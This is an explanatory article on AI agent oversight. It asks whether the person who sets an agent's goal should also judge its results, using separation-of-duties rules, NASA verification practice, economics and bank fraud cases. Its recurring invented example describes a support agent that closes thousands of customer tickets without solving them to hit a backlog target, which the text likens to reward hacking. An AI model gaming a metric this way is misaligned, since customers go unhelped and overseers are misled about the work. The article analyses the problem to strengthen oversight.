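# Independence Between Goal-Setting and Evaluation When Humans Oversee AI Agents

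## Who sets the goal, who does the work and who judges it

Independence between goal-setting and evaluation is a way of supervising AI agents in which the person who decides what an agent should achieve does not also judge the result. Usually, someone thinks of a task, writes instructions, leaves the agent to work, then reviews the result and accepts it or asks for changes. That person is both the goal-setter (whoever decides what the agent should achieve and writes its instructions) and the evaluator (whoever judges the result and decides whether to accept it).

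Accountants, bankers and spacecraft engineers have long had rules about who may check whose work, and people who deploy AI agents have begun to borrow them. Most of these rules stop workers from approving their own work. They do much less to stop a manager from setting the standard and then judging the work against it, which is what a person overseeing an agent usually does. It is unclear whether this makes oversight worse, because the goal-setter has reasons to be lenient but also knows better than anyone what the task was for.

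### From a goal to a released result

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with limited human input. It is built around a foundation model, the kind of large general-purpose model behind a chatbot. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes the rest of the system as a loop in which the agent observes its surroundings, plans, calls tools such as a browser or a ticketing system, updates its memory and checks the outcome.

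Researchers differ on what counts as an AI agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 products, set four conditions for how agentic a product had to be, alongside separate tests of its impact and of how practical it was to include. A product had to make consequential decisions without constant user input. It had to pursue a high-level objective, which in practice meant making at least three tool calls on its own from instructions that left out the steps. It also had to change things in the world, which a plain chatbot does not do, and cope with under-specified instructions. Users can therefore leave many details to the software. The index also borrows a scale that ranks autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, observer. Users nearer the observer end see less of the work as it happens, and more depends on how well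 they judge the result.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as a sequence of decisions that transfers authority and responsibility along with the task. For an agent, the sequence has roughly six steps, which an invented example can illustrate. A support manager at a software company has a backlog of 4,000 open customer requests for help, or tickets, and her director checks that number every month. The manager gives an agent access to the ticketing system and tells it to cut the backlog below 1,000. The agent closes thousands of tickets, many of them without solving the customer's problem. The manager sees that the backlog has fallen to 900 and counts the project a success.

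| Step | What happens in the support department | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | A shorter backlog | Manager |
| Writing the brief | "Cut the backlog below 1,000", plus access to the ticketing system | Manager |
| Fixing acceptance criteria | Nothing in writing; the target of 1,000 serves as the test | Manager |
| Doing the work | Reading, answering and closing tickets | Agent |
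| Judging the result | A look at the backlog figure | Manager |
| Releasing it | Letting the closures stand and reporting the figure upwards | Manager |

The brief is the written instructions that state the agent's task, limits and context. Acceptance criteria are the tests or standards a result must meet before the evaluator accepts it. A goal-setter can easily skip them, as the manager did here. They are easy to write for some tasks and nearly impossible for others. Tomašev and colleagues contrast a mathematical proof, which software can check, with a request to "design a compelling logo", where success depends on preference and somebody has to keep telling the agent what they like.

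The order of judgement and release also varies. A coding agent's work is typically judged first, because the agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that people can review before merging it into the code. A support agent writes to customers as it works, so most of its messages have already gone out by the time the manager checks the figure she judges it by. Tomašev and colleagues list sending an external email as an irreversible action, and recommend tighter control over such actions than over drafting an email.

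Of these steps, choosing the goal is the one with the strongest case for being left to a person. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts tasks such as defining a product or setting a research agenda in a separate tier. In that tier, the human principal (the person on whose behalf the AI works) keeps the authority to set and revise the goal, while the AI contributes analysis and advice. If a person sets the goal, the remaining choice is whether the same person should also judge the work.

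### Separation of duties in accounts departments and banks

Separation of duties is the rule that no one person may control every step of a sensitive process. Accountants separate four jobs: authorising a payment, holding the cash or other assets, recording the transaction, and checking the records against something like a bank statement. A clerk who can approve a supplier, send the money and write up the ledger can pay himself and record the payment as an office expense. If someone else keeps the ledger, he needs an accomplice to do this.

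The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, gives federal managers the rule in *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025). GAO says the rule is meant to reduce error and misuse as well as fraud, and acknowledges that managers cannot rule out collusion, where two employees act together. If an office has too few people to divide the work, GAO tells managers to design another control. Auditors call this a compensating control, and one example is a later review of a sample of transactions.

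The Association of Corporate Treasurers advises in ACT Wiki's *Four eyes* that jobs be divided so that nobody can, in the ordinary course of their job, both commit a fraud or error and conceal it. So in a bank the front office agrees a deal and the back office settles it. The Saudi central bank's rule for branches of foreign banks, SAMA's *Segregation of Functions* (2019), forbids giving any one person unrestricted authority to initiate a transaction, bind the branch, make the payment and account for it.

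Banks use a simple separation of roles every day, which they call maker-checker. One person, the maker, creates a payment request, and another, the checker, examines and approves it. Citi, explaining the procedure to business customers, emphasizes that everyone eventually makes an honest mistake, however clever or well trained, and that a second person may catch it.

A bank's checker can usually compare a payment against something the maker didn't decide, such as the amount on an invoice, an account number or a spending limit that someone else set. The checker can do this well without judging whether the firm should buy the goods at all. This works well for payments, where the standard mostly comes from outside the pair, but less well when the maker or checker has just made up the standard.

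### Two parties and one standard

An agent and its user look like a maker and a checker. GitHub (2025), which runs the main platform for sharing and reviewing code, says that a user delegates a task to its Copilot coding agent, which works in the background and then requests the user's review. This arrangement satisfies a control that requires only that the maker and the checker be different parties.

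*ContextNest* (2026), a design for controlling which documents AI agents may draw on, includes a rule, written as a formula, that whoever moves a document from draft to published must not be its author. If *d* is whoever does the work, *e* the evaluator and *g* the goal-setter, the rule requires *e* ≠ *d* and has no term for *g*. When the support manager reviews her agent's work, the agent is *d* and she is both *e* and *g*, so the review meets the rule even though the same person sets the goal and judges the work.

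This problem is older than AI, since managers have always set tasks and judged the results themselves, without an auditor. But an employee told to clear 3,000 tickets in a month would quite likely ask whether the manager meant to close them even if they were unresolved, or complain where others could hear. Tomašev and colleagues expect less of this pushback from agents, whose tendency to agree with users and follow instructions can make them slow to challenge a request. Replacing a team with agents therefore removes people who might have objected to the goal.

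GitHub has closed part of the gap on its own platform. Under GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a repository (a project's store of code) requires approvals, the approval of the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count towards the required number, so another reviewer has to approve. GitHub in effect treats the requester as a kind of author. The rule does not apply to repositories that require no approvals. Since September 2026, administrators have also been able to let Copilot's own code reviewer submit approvals that count, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). The setting is off by default, but where it is on, a counted approval need not come from a person.

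A second name in the record does not prove who applied the standard. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes Bashi AI, a London start-up, from the inside. The technical lead there set priorities, wrote the agents' briefs and made or delegated the acceptance decisions, while the platform recorded approvals from accounts other than the author's.

### Execution errors and specification errors

How much the gap matters depends on whether the error is in the execution or the specification. An execution error is a failure to do what the brief asked. A specification error is a fault in the brief itself, so a result can satisfy the brief and still be wrong.

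Engineers make a similar distinction between verification and validation. *IV&V Surveillance*, a NASA handbook page on independent verification and validation, defines verification as gathering evidence that software conforms to its requirements and design specifications. Validation is gathering evidence that those documents have the right content and that the software solves the right problem. Verification catches execution errors, but catching specification errors requires validation, which a reviewer who has only the brief cannot do. In Steve Easterbrook's account of NASA's practice, independent reviewers make sure that the requirements are complete, consistent and valid before there is any finished software to test.

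The support case is a specification error, because the manager asked for fewer open tickets and got them. If the manager had told the agent in the brief to close a ticket only after the customer confirmed a fix, the same closures would have been an execution error, and anyone who compared a few tickets with the brief would have spotted it.

This classification is open to dispute, because any sensible person knows that "cut the backlog" means "by helping people", so the agent could be blamed for failing to understand it. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reward misspecification, where designers give a system an incomplete objective, from reward hacking, where the system exploits loopholes in the objective to score well while defeating its purpose. The support agent's behaviour fits both descriptions. The practical reason to classify it as a specification problem is that an evaluator who compares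 the result with the brief can't see the fault, whoever is to blame.

A case close to the invented one may have happened. A blog post on tianpan.co (2026) describes a support leader at an unnamed company who was delighted with a new agent's 78% deflection rate, the share of conversations that never reach a human. The figure looked good for three months. Then the revenue operations team compared groups of customers and found that those who had dealt with the bot on a billing question were leaving at 1.7 times the rate of those who had not. This is a second-hand anecdote, and people with billing problems may have been more likely to leave anyway. Still, the measure's weakness is well known in the industry. Atlassian, which sells support software, warns customers that the share of contacts an AI handles does not show whether anyone got help, and its competitor Zendesk recommends tracking how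 many customers come back with the same issue.

### Stake, authority and assumptions

An evaluator is independent, as the term is used here, if they have no stake in the result, are not under the goal-setter's authority, and do not share the goal-setter's assumptions. A stake can be a bonus, a promise to the board, or pride. Authority is the goal-setter's power over the evaluator's job or over what the evaluator may look at. Assumptions are whatever the goal-setter took for granted when writing the brief, for example that a closed ticket means the problem was solved.

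NASA's standard for checking critical software requires three kinds of independence that loosely match stake, authority and assumptions. They are financial independence (a group outside the development organisation controls the reviewers' budget), managerial independence (the reviewers sit in another organisation and choose what to examine) and technical independence (they took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of the problem). The match is loose because controlling a budget is narrower than having a stake, and because NASA is mainly concerned about the developer, whereas the concern with an agent is the person who commissioned the work. But in a 1992 letter that appears in the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), NASA's safety office covered that person too. It described the independent reviewer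 as an organisation that is neither the developer nor the acquirer of the software (*e* ≠ *d* and *e* ≠ *g*).

An evaluator can have one of the three kinds of independence without the others. In the Shuttle programme, the safety office at the Johnson Space Center reported to the centre's director, outside the programme's chain of command, but got part of its review money from the programme. The National Research Council judged the office managerially but not financially independent. The council also describes reviewers who work inside the development team, share its checklists and answer to the same managers. These reviewers have none of the three, and the council saw a risk that they would approve a faulty group decision without noticing. However, Air Force representatives told the council that the further reviewers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to arrive.

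In the support department, the manager lacks all three freedoms. The backlog is her own target, she answers to nobody when she judges it, and she interprets the figure using the same assumption that produced the brief. Having her deputy judge the result would change little, since the deputy works for her and would probably look at the same dashboard. An accountant from another department would have no stake in the result and no reason to fear her. If asked to confirm that the backlog is below 1,000, the accountant would correctly do so, but would be accepting her assumption along with her criterion. This is why adding a reviewer so often fails to catch a specification error.

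The people who deal with customers are best placed to notice the mistake. A support worker who hears the same complaint for the third time knows within a day that something is wrong, but reports to the manager. An analyst who studies renewals doesn't report to her, but would find out months later. The customers know immediately, though nobody has asked them. If the manager read fifty of the closed tickets, she would see the mistake faster than any outsider, because only she knows that this is not what she meant.

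## Why a goal-setter might judge worse, and why they might judge better

The support manager could have found her mistake by reading fifty closed tickets. Whether she takes the trouble depends partly on how much she would lose from a bad result. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, the economists Fama and Jensen (1983) tried to explain why large companies survive even though their managers lose little when they waste shareholders' money.

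### Who pays for a bad result

Fama and Jensen break a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing how to use resources), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation (carrying out the chosen proposals), and monitoring (measuring and rewarding the performance of the people involved). They call initiation and implementation "decision management" because the same people usually do both, and they call ratification and monitoring "decision control".

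"Separation of Ownership and Control" (Fama and Jensen, 1983) argues that when the people who manage decisions don't bear much of the resulting gain or loss, the organisations that last give control, meaning the approval and monitoring of those decisions, to somebody else. When a few people both manage and control, they tend to own the business as well. A shopkeeper orders her own stock and judges for herself whether the order was wise. She doesn't need a board to check her, because she pays for whatever doesn't sell. In a small firm, one or two people may also hold nearly all the knowledge that bears on a decision, and explaining it to a separate judge would take a lot of work.

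Small non-profit theatre and music groups are a useful case because the two considerations conflict there. The artistic director picks the performers, watches over their work and makes most of the big decisions, so if only knowledge mattered, the director would be left in charge of everything. But nobody owns the group, and the money comes from donors. Fama and Jensen note that such groups nearly always have a board that hires and evaluates the director. They support their theory by describing how companies, partnerships, mutual funds and charities are organised, but they didn't measure whether organisations that broke the pattern did worse.

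In the support department, the manager initiates when she writes the brief and monitors when she looks at the backlog figure. The agent implements, and nobody ratifies the brief. Using an agent has separated initiation from implementation, which Fama and Jensen were content to leave with one person. But the manager still both initiates and monitors, and Fama and Jensen were worried about that combination.

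So a goal-setter who bears the whole loss has less need of a separate judge. If a freelance translator has an agent build an invoicing tool for her own use and accepts a bad one, she is the person who doesn't get paid. The support manager, like most employees, bears only part of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading a sample of tickets takes $200 of her time and has a 5% chance of averting a $20,000 loss. The check is worth $1,000 to the company. If she would bear only a tenth of the loss, the check is worth $100 to her, which is less than the $200 of her time, so she skips it without being lazy or dishonest.

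The theory addresses incentives, but they are only part of the problem. Bearing the loss gives the translator a reason to check carefully, but her own assumptions may still keep her from noticing that she asked for the wrong thing. And if the tool leaks her clients' addresses, much of the loss falls on the clients, so the argument for leaving her alone no longer holds.

### Fraud that needs an accomplice

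David Clark and David Wilson brought the accountants' version of this idea into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). In their purchasing example, dividing duties this way means that several employees would have to conspire to make the company pay for goods that never arrived. They also suggested choosing people for each step at random, so that a thief can't count on being paired with his accomplice. One of their rules addresses a problem close to the goal-setter's. Whoever certifies a procedure may not also run it, so changing how the company handles its records takes at least two people.

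Dividing duties works less well when people do conspire, and Tirole (1985) modelled the loss in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*. An owner employs a worker, who makes pieces, and an engineer, who inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty. If the engineer earns the same whatever she reports, she has no reason to lie, and the owner can base the worker's pay on her report. Tirole then lets the worker and the engineer make a private deal. The worker earns less for every fault she reports, so he gains from a clean report and can share the gain with her. In this example, the owner learns nothing from the reports and would do better not to employ an engineer.

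That result is extreme because the owner sees only that pieces arrived. Tirole notes that if the owner can observe something else that tracks quality, the owner can tie the engineer's pay to it, and she becomes useful again. Tirole also finds an exception much like Fama and Jensen's. If the engineer is willing to bear all the financial risk of the output, her deals with the worker cost the owner nothing.

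The favours in such deals are mostly not cash. Tirole cites the sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in the French tobacco monopoly usually sided with the workers, which made it very hard to get information about their shops from them. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds another kind of deal, in which the worker pays the supervisor in advance to stop monitoring.

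The risk of a worker bribing the supervisor mostly disappears with an AI agent, which has no wages to share. But the manager doesn't need a bribe to report that her project went well, since she already benefits from saying so. Tirole keeps his engineer honest by paying her the same whatever she reports, whereas someone reporting on her own project almost always has a stake in what she says. She also doesn't need a bribe to skip checking the work, because checking takes time.

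The risk of collusion between people is just as high. Two managers who approve the work of each other's agents can easily come to an understanding, perhaps without discussing it. Tirole argues that long relationships make such coalitions easier to sustain, and gives this as one reason organisations use outside consultants and rotate officials.

Clark and Wilson's protection also changes when one party is software. It works partly because a person invited to join a fraud may refuse or tell somebody. An agent might refuse a plainly criminal instruction, but Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to challenge requests less than people do, and an instruction to cut a backlog doesn't look like fraud. A company that wants two people to vouch for a result shouldn't count the agent as one of them.

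### What each judge misses

Two honest, diligent judges can still miss different errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of an agent's tasks contain an execution error and another 5% contain a specification error, with no task containing both. Because the goal-setter knows exactly what the brief asked for, she catches 80% of the execution errors, but because she wrote it, she catches only 20% of the specification errors. An outsider who doesn't share her assumptions catches 70% of the execution errors and 50% of the specification errors.

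| Who judges | Execution errors accepted | Specification errors accepted | Bad results accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setter | 2.0% of tasks | 4.0% | 6.0% |
| Outsider | 3.0% | 2.5% | 5.5% |
| Both, if their misses are independent | 0.6% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Both, if their misses overlap as far as possible | 2.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

Replacing the goal-setter with the outsider helps a little here, and it is easy to work out when it helps in general. Let *x* be the share of tasks with an execution error and *s* the share with a specification error. Write *g* for the goal-setter's catch rate and *o* for the outsider's, with a subscript for the type of error. The swap lets fewer bad results through if

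*s* × (*o*ₛ − *g*ₛ) > *x* × (*g*ₓ − *o*ₓ).

The left side is the outsider's gain on specification errors, which in the example is 5% × 0.3, or 1.5 percentage points. The right side is the outsider's loss on execution errors, which is 10% × 0.1, or 1 percentage point. With these catch rates, the swap helps whenever specification errors are more than a third as common as execution errors. A team whose good briefs keep specification errors to 3% of tasks would do better to keep the goal-setter as judge.

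This result depends mostly on the outsider catching 50% of specification errors. If the company gives the outsider only the brief, as with the accountant who confirms that the backlog is below 1,000, the outsider catches none of these errors and 8% of tasks end in an accepted bad result. That is worse than keeping the goal-setter as evaluator. The swap is worth making only if the outsider catches more than 40% of specification errors.

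The harm each mistake does can change the answer in either direction. If a specification error does three times as much damage as an execution error, switching to an outside judge is worthwhile once specification errors are more than a ninth as common as execution errors. But the calculations so far leave out good work that a judge wrongly rejects, and an outsider who doesn't know what the manager wanted will probably reject more of it. Suppose the goal-setter rejects 1% of good results and the outsider rejects 5%. Good results make up 85% of tasks, so the outsider wrongly rejects an extra 3.4% of all tasks to stop an extra 0.5%. That is worthwhile only if accepting a bad result does nearly seven times as much harm as rejecting a good one. It often does, for instance when the agent is writing to customers, but not when the agent is writing a first draft of an internal memo.

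Adding the outsider to the goal-setter looks far better than swapping them, because it cuts accepted bad results from 6% to 2.6%. But this assumes that their misses are independent, meaning that the outsider is just as likely to catch an error the goal-setter missed as any other error. In general, the chance that both miss an error is

*m*₁ × *m*₂ + *c*,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their separate miss rates and *c* is the covariance, which measures how far they tend to miss the same errors. Independence means that *c* is zero. It is usually positive, since an error that is hard for one person to see tends to be hard for others too.

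Of 100 specification errors, the goal-setter misses 80 and the outsider misses 50. Both miss 40 if their misses are independent, and 50 if the goal-setter also misses every error the outsider misses. Overlap has a larger effect on execution errors. Of 100 execution errors, the goal-setter misses 20 and the outsider misses 30, so both miss 6 if their misses are independent and 20 if they overlap completely. With complete overlap, 4.5% of tasks end in an accepted bad result, and the second judge has lowered that rate by 1.5 percentage points, instead of the 3.4 points with independent misses.

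This still assumes that the outsider catches half of the specification errors. If the second judge is the manager's deputy, who thinks as she does and catches only the same 20%, that advantage disappears too. The figure returns to 6%, and the company pays two people to do the work of one. A second reviewer who reads only a sample would cost less, but shared blind spots would limit that reviewer in the same way.

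### What the goal-setter knows

A brief leaves out most of what its author wants. When the support manager tells her agent to write politely to customers, she may not mention that one large client is close to leaving and hates form letters. An outsider would accept a polite form letter to that client, but the manager would stop it.

Giving the outsider the final decision doesn't give them this knowledge. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions, which depends on who has the information. If the outsider has to ask the manager what a good result would look like and approves the result on that basis, the outsider has only formal authority and the manager is still judging the result.

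People often don't know what they want until they see some results, which limits the obvious remedy of having the goal-setter write everything down beforehand. The best-known evidence is in *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which introduces EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic tests for the output of large language models (LLMs). The user chooses criteria and marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the tests that agree best with those marks.

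Nine people who had built LLM products for companies tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The researchers gave them a task in which a model picked out up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and described each name in a sentence. Participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they discovered those criteria through the marking itself, which Shankar and colleagues called "criteria drift".

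Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by failing any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but later wanted to pass an output if most of the items were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another, who had chosen criteria before looking closely at any outputs, thought the tool should make everyone read at least 20 first. But people who had read outputs first also kept revising their criteria. One participant admitted to marking outputs as bad just to be consistent with earlier marks.

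Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because people were adapting them to whatever the model produced. If they are right, a company can't simply have the goal-setter write acceptance criteria once and then hand the judging to somebody else. The new judge will keep finding cases the criteria don't cover, and somebody will have to decide what the goal-setter would have wanted.

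The study is small, and it only indirectly supports the idea that goal-setters judge better. Six of the nine participants kept the researchers' instructions unchanged, so they were judging a task that somebody else had set. Their behavior shows that people learn what matters by looking at results, but not that the author of a brief learns it better than another careful reader would.

It is also hard to tell whether someone who revises a criterion is correcting it or excusing a bad result. A participant who moved from "all proper nouns" to "mostly proper nouns" could have realised that the strict rule was silly, or could equally have got used to the model breaking it. The second explanation is more worrying when the participant set the goal, because of escalation bias, the tendency to judge one's own choices more favourably.

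Later work supports the basic finding but also complicates it. In *iRULER* (2026), a study of AI feedback on writing, participants found logical flaws in their own marking schemes once they applied them to actual texts. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues asked five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten ordinary users to write criteria for an LLM's answers, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three answers. Criteria drifted here too, but the experts wrote many of theirs before seeing any answer. One dietitian wanted recommended cereals to contain less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar, a standard that came from her training rather than from the model.

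So where a profession has a standard, an outsider can bring one of their own before seeing the results. There is some reason to prefer this, because someone who works out the standard only by looking at results may never think about what is missing from them, which in the support department was a solved problem. After reading the answers, all the groups in Szymanski's study wrote criteria about features that were present in them.

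An outsider is much less useful as a judge when the standard is a matter of taste. *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (2026) found that evaluators of AI-generated designs agreed more about whether a design followed the prompt than about whether it looked good. They also tended to agree about faults such as unreadable text. A company can safely let somebody else check that a poster's text is legible, but if the poster is supposed to please the marketing director, it makes sense to ask her whether she likes it.

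One person's judgment can also vary over time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), 63 researchers rated the same research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. Their two scores agreed only moderately, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The average score rose by 0.44 on a ten-point scale, but that could be chance, so the variation looks more like noise than a standard moving in one direction. The weight the researchers gave to criteria such as originality and feasibility stayed stable. A goal-setter who judges her own agent may therefore know what she cares about and still score the same result differently a month later.

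Standards do seem to shift over longer periods, and people don't always become more lenient. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt and compare answers from two unnamed models. For the same pairs of unchanged models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024. The share also rose over time within individual voters' own votes. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's win rate showed no trend in 2024.

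These voters set the task and then judged the answer, as a goal-setter does, and they became harsher. They had no stake in either model and didn't know which was which. This suggests that combining the roles doesn't by itself make people generous, and that a stake in the result is more likely to do so. It also suggests that a goal-setter will judge more consistently by comparing two results side by side than by deciding whether one result is good enough.

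Changing the judge adds noise to the scores. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) reports that at one company that had deployed an AI agent, changes in who reviewed the agent's work hid a real improvement in its scores until the researchers adjusted for those changes. A company that brings in a different outsider each month may not be able to tell whether its agent is getting better.

The worked example assumes that the goal-setter catches 20% of specification errors, which describes someone who judges from a dashboard, or from a quick look at work she already expects to like. She needs to catch only 30% to match the outsider's overall result. If reading the actual output raised her catch rate to 60%, she would accept bad results in 4% of tasks, compared with the outsider's 5.5%. Criteria drift gives some reason to think that reading would help, though none of these studies measured how much.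 For many teams, it would be sensible to have the goal-setter try reading the output before hiring anyone.

### When two checkers rely on each other

If a company does add a second judge, both people may check less carefully because the other one is there. The paper *Redundancy and Reliability* works this out formally. Each of *n* checkers chooses *p*, the chance of missing an error. An error gets through only if everybody misses it, and then it costs each checker *B*. Being careful also has a cost, *c*(*p*), which goes up as *p* goes down. When every checker makes the best choice given what the others do, and all choose alike,

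*p*ⁿ⁻¹ × *B* = −*c*′(*p*).

The left side is what a checker loses by being slightly more likely to miss an error, and the right side is the effort saved. With more colleagues, someone else is more likely to catch the error, so each person's care matters less and *p* rises with *n*.

The team may still do better as a whole, depending on how much effort care takes. Suppose halving one's miss rate always takes the same amount of extra effort, so that *c*(*p*) = −*k* ln *p* for some constant *k*. The condition then becomes *p*ⁿ = *k*/*B*. The left side is the chance that an error gets past the whole team, and the right side doesn't depend on *n*, so two checkers let through as many errors as one.

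Experiments have come close to that result. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, people who shared the job of watching an automated system cross-checked it less than people working alone and found 25% fewer of its failures. Even together, they did no better than one person. Psychologists call this social loafing, and it also happens when the colleague is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), people inspected circuit boards for defects, either alone or after a fairly reliable robot had inspected them. On the five occasions used for the comparison, people working after the robot found 3.3 defects on average and people working alone found 4.2. A person who reviews an agent's work after an automatic checker has passed it is in much the same position.

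In the worked example, if the goal-setter and the outsider each catch 25% fewer errors of both kinds, the share of tasks with an accepted bad result rises from 2.6% to about 4.6%, even though their misses are still independent. The 25% figure is only a rough guide, because watching an automated system isn't the same as judging an agent's work.

Loafing isn't inevitable. When participants in the monitoring experiment expected feedback on their individual performance, they checked about as carefully as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person. A second judge is therefore more useful if someone tracks what each judge catches.

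Hospitals have long used double checks, with modest results. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* describes a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications when two people checked and 2.98 when one did. The researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. One reason may be that the checks are rarely independent. The review *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* reports that even where nurses perform more than 90% of the required double checks, only about 1% of the checks are fully independent. The second nurse usually already knows what the first one found, and observers saw no significant drop in errors from such checks.

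The review recommends that the second nurse compare the dose with the doctor's original order before hearing anything from the first. This works because neither nurse wrote the order. But the goal-setter writes the AI agent's brief, so an outsider needs something else to check the result against, such as the customers' replies.

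## What fraud cases and fraud surveys show

Inquiries into large frauds are some of the most detailed records of failed oversight, because investigators try to establish who set the targets, who did the work, who was supposed to check it and what the checkers saw. Companies seldom examine ordinary bad decisions as closely. The inquiries into three banks are useful to compare because the checkers had a different relationship to the work at each bank.

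| | Barings (1995) | Société Générale (2008) | Wells Fargo (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the aim | Managers in London, who wanted low-risk trading profits | Trading managers, who wanted profits within risk limits | Leaders of the retail bank, who set sales goals |
| Who acted | One trader | One trader | Branch staff |
| Who checked | The same trader, who also ran the office that recorded his deals | The trader's managers, and separate operations, accounting and risk departments | A risk officer who reported to the head of the retail bank, and central risk and audit staff |
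| What the checks missed | Large bets with no protection against loss | Bets of up to €49 billion, hidden behind false trades | Goals that pushed staff to open accounts customers hadn't asked for |
| Loss | £827 million at the collapse, later £927 million | €4.9 billion | $185 million in penalties, besides the harm to customers |

### Barings: a trader who kept his own records

Nick Leeson ran both the front office, where he traded, and the back office, which settled and recorded his trades, at the Singapore futures business of Barings, a British merchant bank. His managers in London thought they were funding arbitrage, a low-risk way to profit from small price differences between markets. The Independent, summarising the official inquiry, reported that Leeson was instead speculating on Japanese stocks and bonds without limiting his possible losses, and that he falsified the books so that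 nobody in London knew. According to Human Factors 101's *Barings Bank*, the loss stood at £827 million when the bank collapsed in February 1995 and reached £927 million once all positions had closed.

London's aim was reasonable, and Leeson ignored it. In the terms used for agents, this was a deliberate execution error, and Leeson evaluated his own work. A second person could have found the losses by comparing his records with the exchange's, as a bank's checker compares a payment with an invoice. A company makes the same mistake as Barings when it accepts an AI agent's own report that its work passed every test.

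But Barings had warnings. IIA-Australia, an institute of internal auditors, recounts that the bank's audit team reportedly told senior managers that control of both offices put too much power in one person's hands, but the managers left Leeson in charge of both. Inspectors for Singapore's finance ministry found that senior executives had also tried to hinder an investigation into a discrepancy that outside auditors had noticed, the South China Morning Post reported. Neither group of auditors worked for Leeson, and both noticed something wrong, but they needed his superiors to act on it. Those superiors may have been reluctant to question a business that seemed to be doing so well; the bank's chairman, Peter Baring, had found its earnings "pleasantly surprising".

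The official account also has an independence problem. The Governor of the Bank of England, which had supervised Barings, chaired the inquiry behind the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995). *‘The Old Lady and the Alchemist’ or ‘The Collapse of Barings’* argued that the inquiry spared the Bank and blamed Leeson and one of the Bank's managers. The inquiry also couldn't establish Leeson's motives or rule out accomplices, according to The Independent. These problems cast little doubt on the importance of Leeson's double role, which Singapore's inspectors also criticised.

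### Société Générale: separate departments that took the trader's word

At Société Générale, a large French bank, an operations division settled Jérôme Kerviel's trades, and the accounting and risk departments ran their own checks. Yet by January 2008 he had built up a €49 billion bet on stock market indices, according to Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), a report by the bank's internal inspectors. He entered false trades that seemed to cancel out the risk of the real ones, then deleted them before anyone was due to confirm them. The inspectors counted 947 such trades. After discovering the bet, the bank sold it off over three days and lost €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the €1.5 billion that Kerviel had made in 2007 and hidden.

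The inspectors found that control staff had mostly followed their procedures but had rarely gone beyond them, and that no procedure covered cancelled trades. Kerviel's trading set off 93 internal alerts, according to *Kerviel acted alone, SG report finds*, and staff were too ready to accept his explanations. In July 2007, for instance, a colleague asked Kerviel's trading assistant about a discrepancy in the accounts. The assistant asked Kerviel and passed on his answer unchanged. In November the derivatives exchange Eurex wrote to the bank about Kerviel's trading, including purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion within two hours. The department that dealt with Eurex sent Kerviel's explanation to his manager to verify, but the manager didn't react.

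Most of the people asking these questions worked outside Kerviel's department and had no obvious stake in his trades. But they got their evidence from him, so their independence helped little. A reviewer makes the same mistake if she asks an AI agent why it closed a ticket and accepts a plausible answer without opening the ticket.

The trading assistant belonged to the operations division and was supposed to provide the first check on Kerviel's trades. In practice he spent his time supporting Kerviel and entered almost 15% of the false trades himself. The inspectors suspected collusion but left that question to the courts. Even if the assistant suspected nothing, someone whose whole job is to help one trader is badly placed to challenge him.

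Kerviel's own managers could have caught him too. After his direct manager resigned in January 2007, nobody filled the position for two and a half months, and in March Kerviel himself approved the earnings figure for his main area of trading. The new manager checked that the desk's net position stayed within its €125 million limit, but this couldn't reveal the fraud because Kerviel had entered the false trades to make the net position look small. The manager didn't look at the bank's tool for explaining the desk's profits or its database of every trade. The inspectors thought that regular use of these would have exposed the fraud.

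Kerviel's superiors should also have questioned his good results. In 2007 he reported €25 million from trading on the bank's own account, and none of them asked for a detailed examination. The inspectors later calculated that the strategy supposedly behind this profit had made only about €3 million.

Société Générale's inspectors concluded that Jérôme Kerviel's superiors didn't know about the fraud. Mediapart reports that Kerviel has insisted they knew about his excesses. Accountancy Age's *Rules widely flouted at SocGen* quotes a former risk auditor at the bank who called its inspections a sham, carried out by junior staff without the clout to check on traders. Neither source is ideal, because the auditor left in 2004, before the fraud began, and the inspectors were investigating their own employer. If the critics are right, more procedures wouldn't have helped much, because the checkers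 needed more standing and the managers needed a reason to care.

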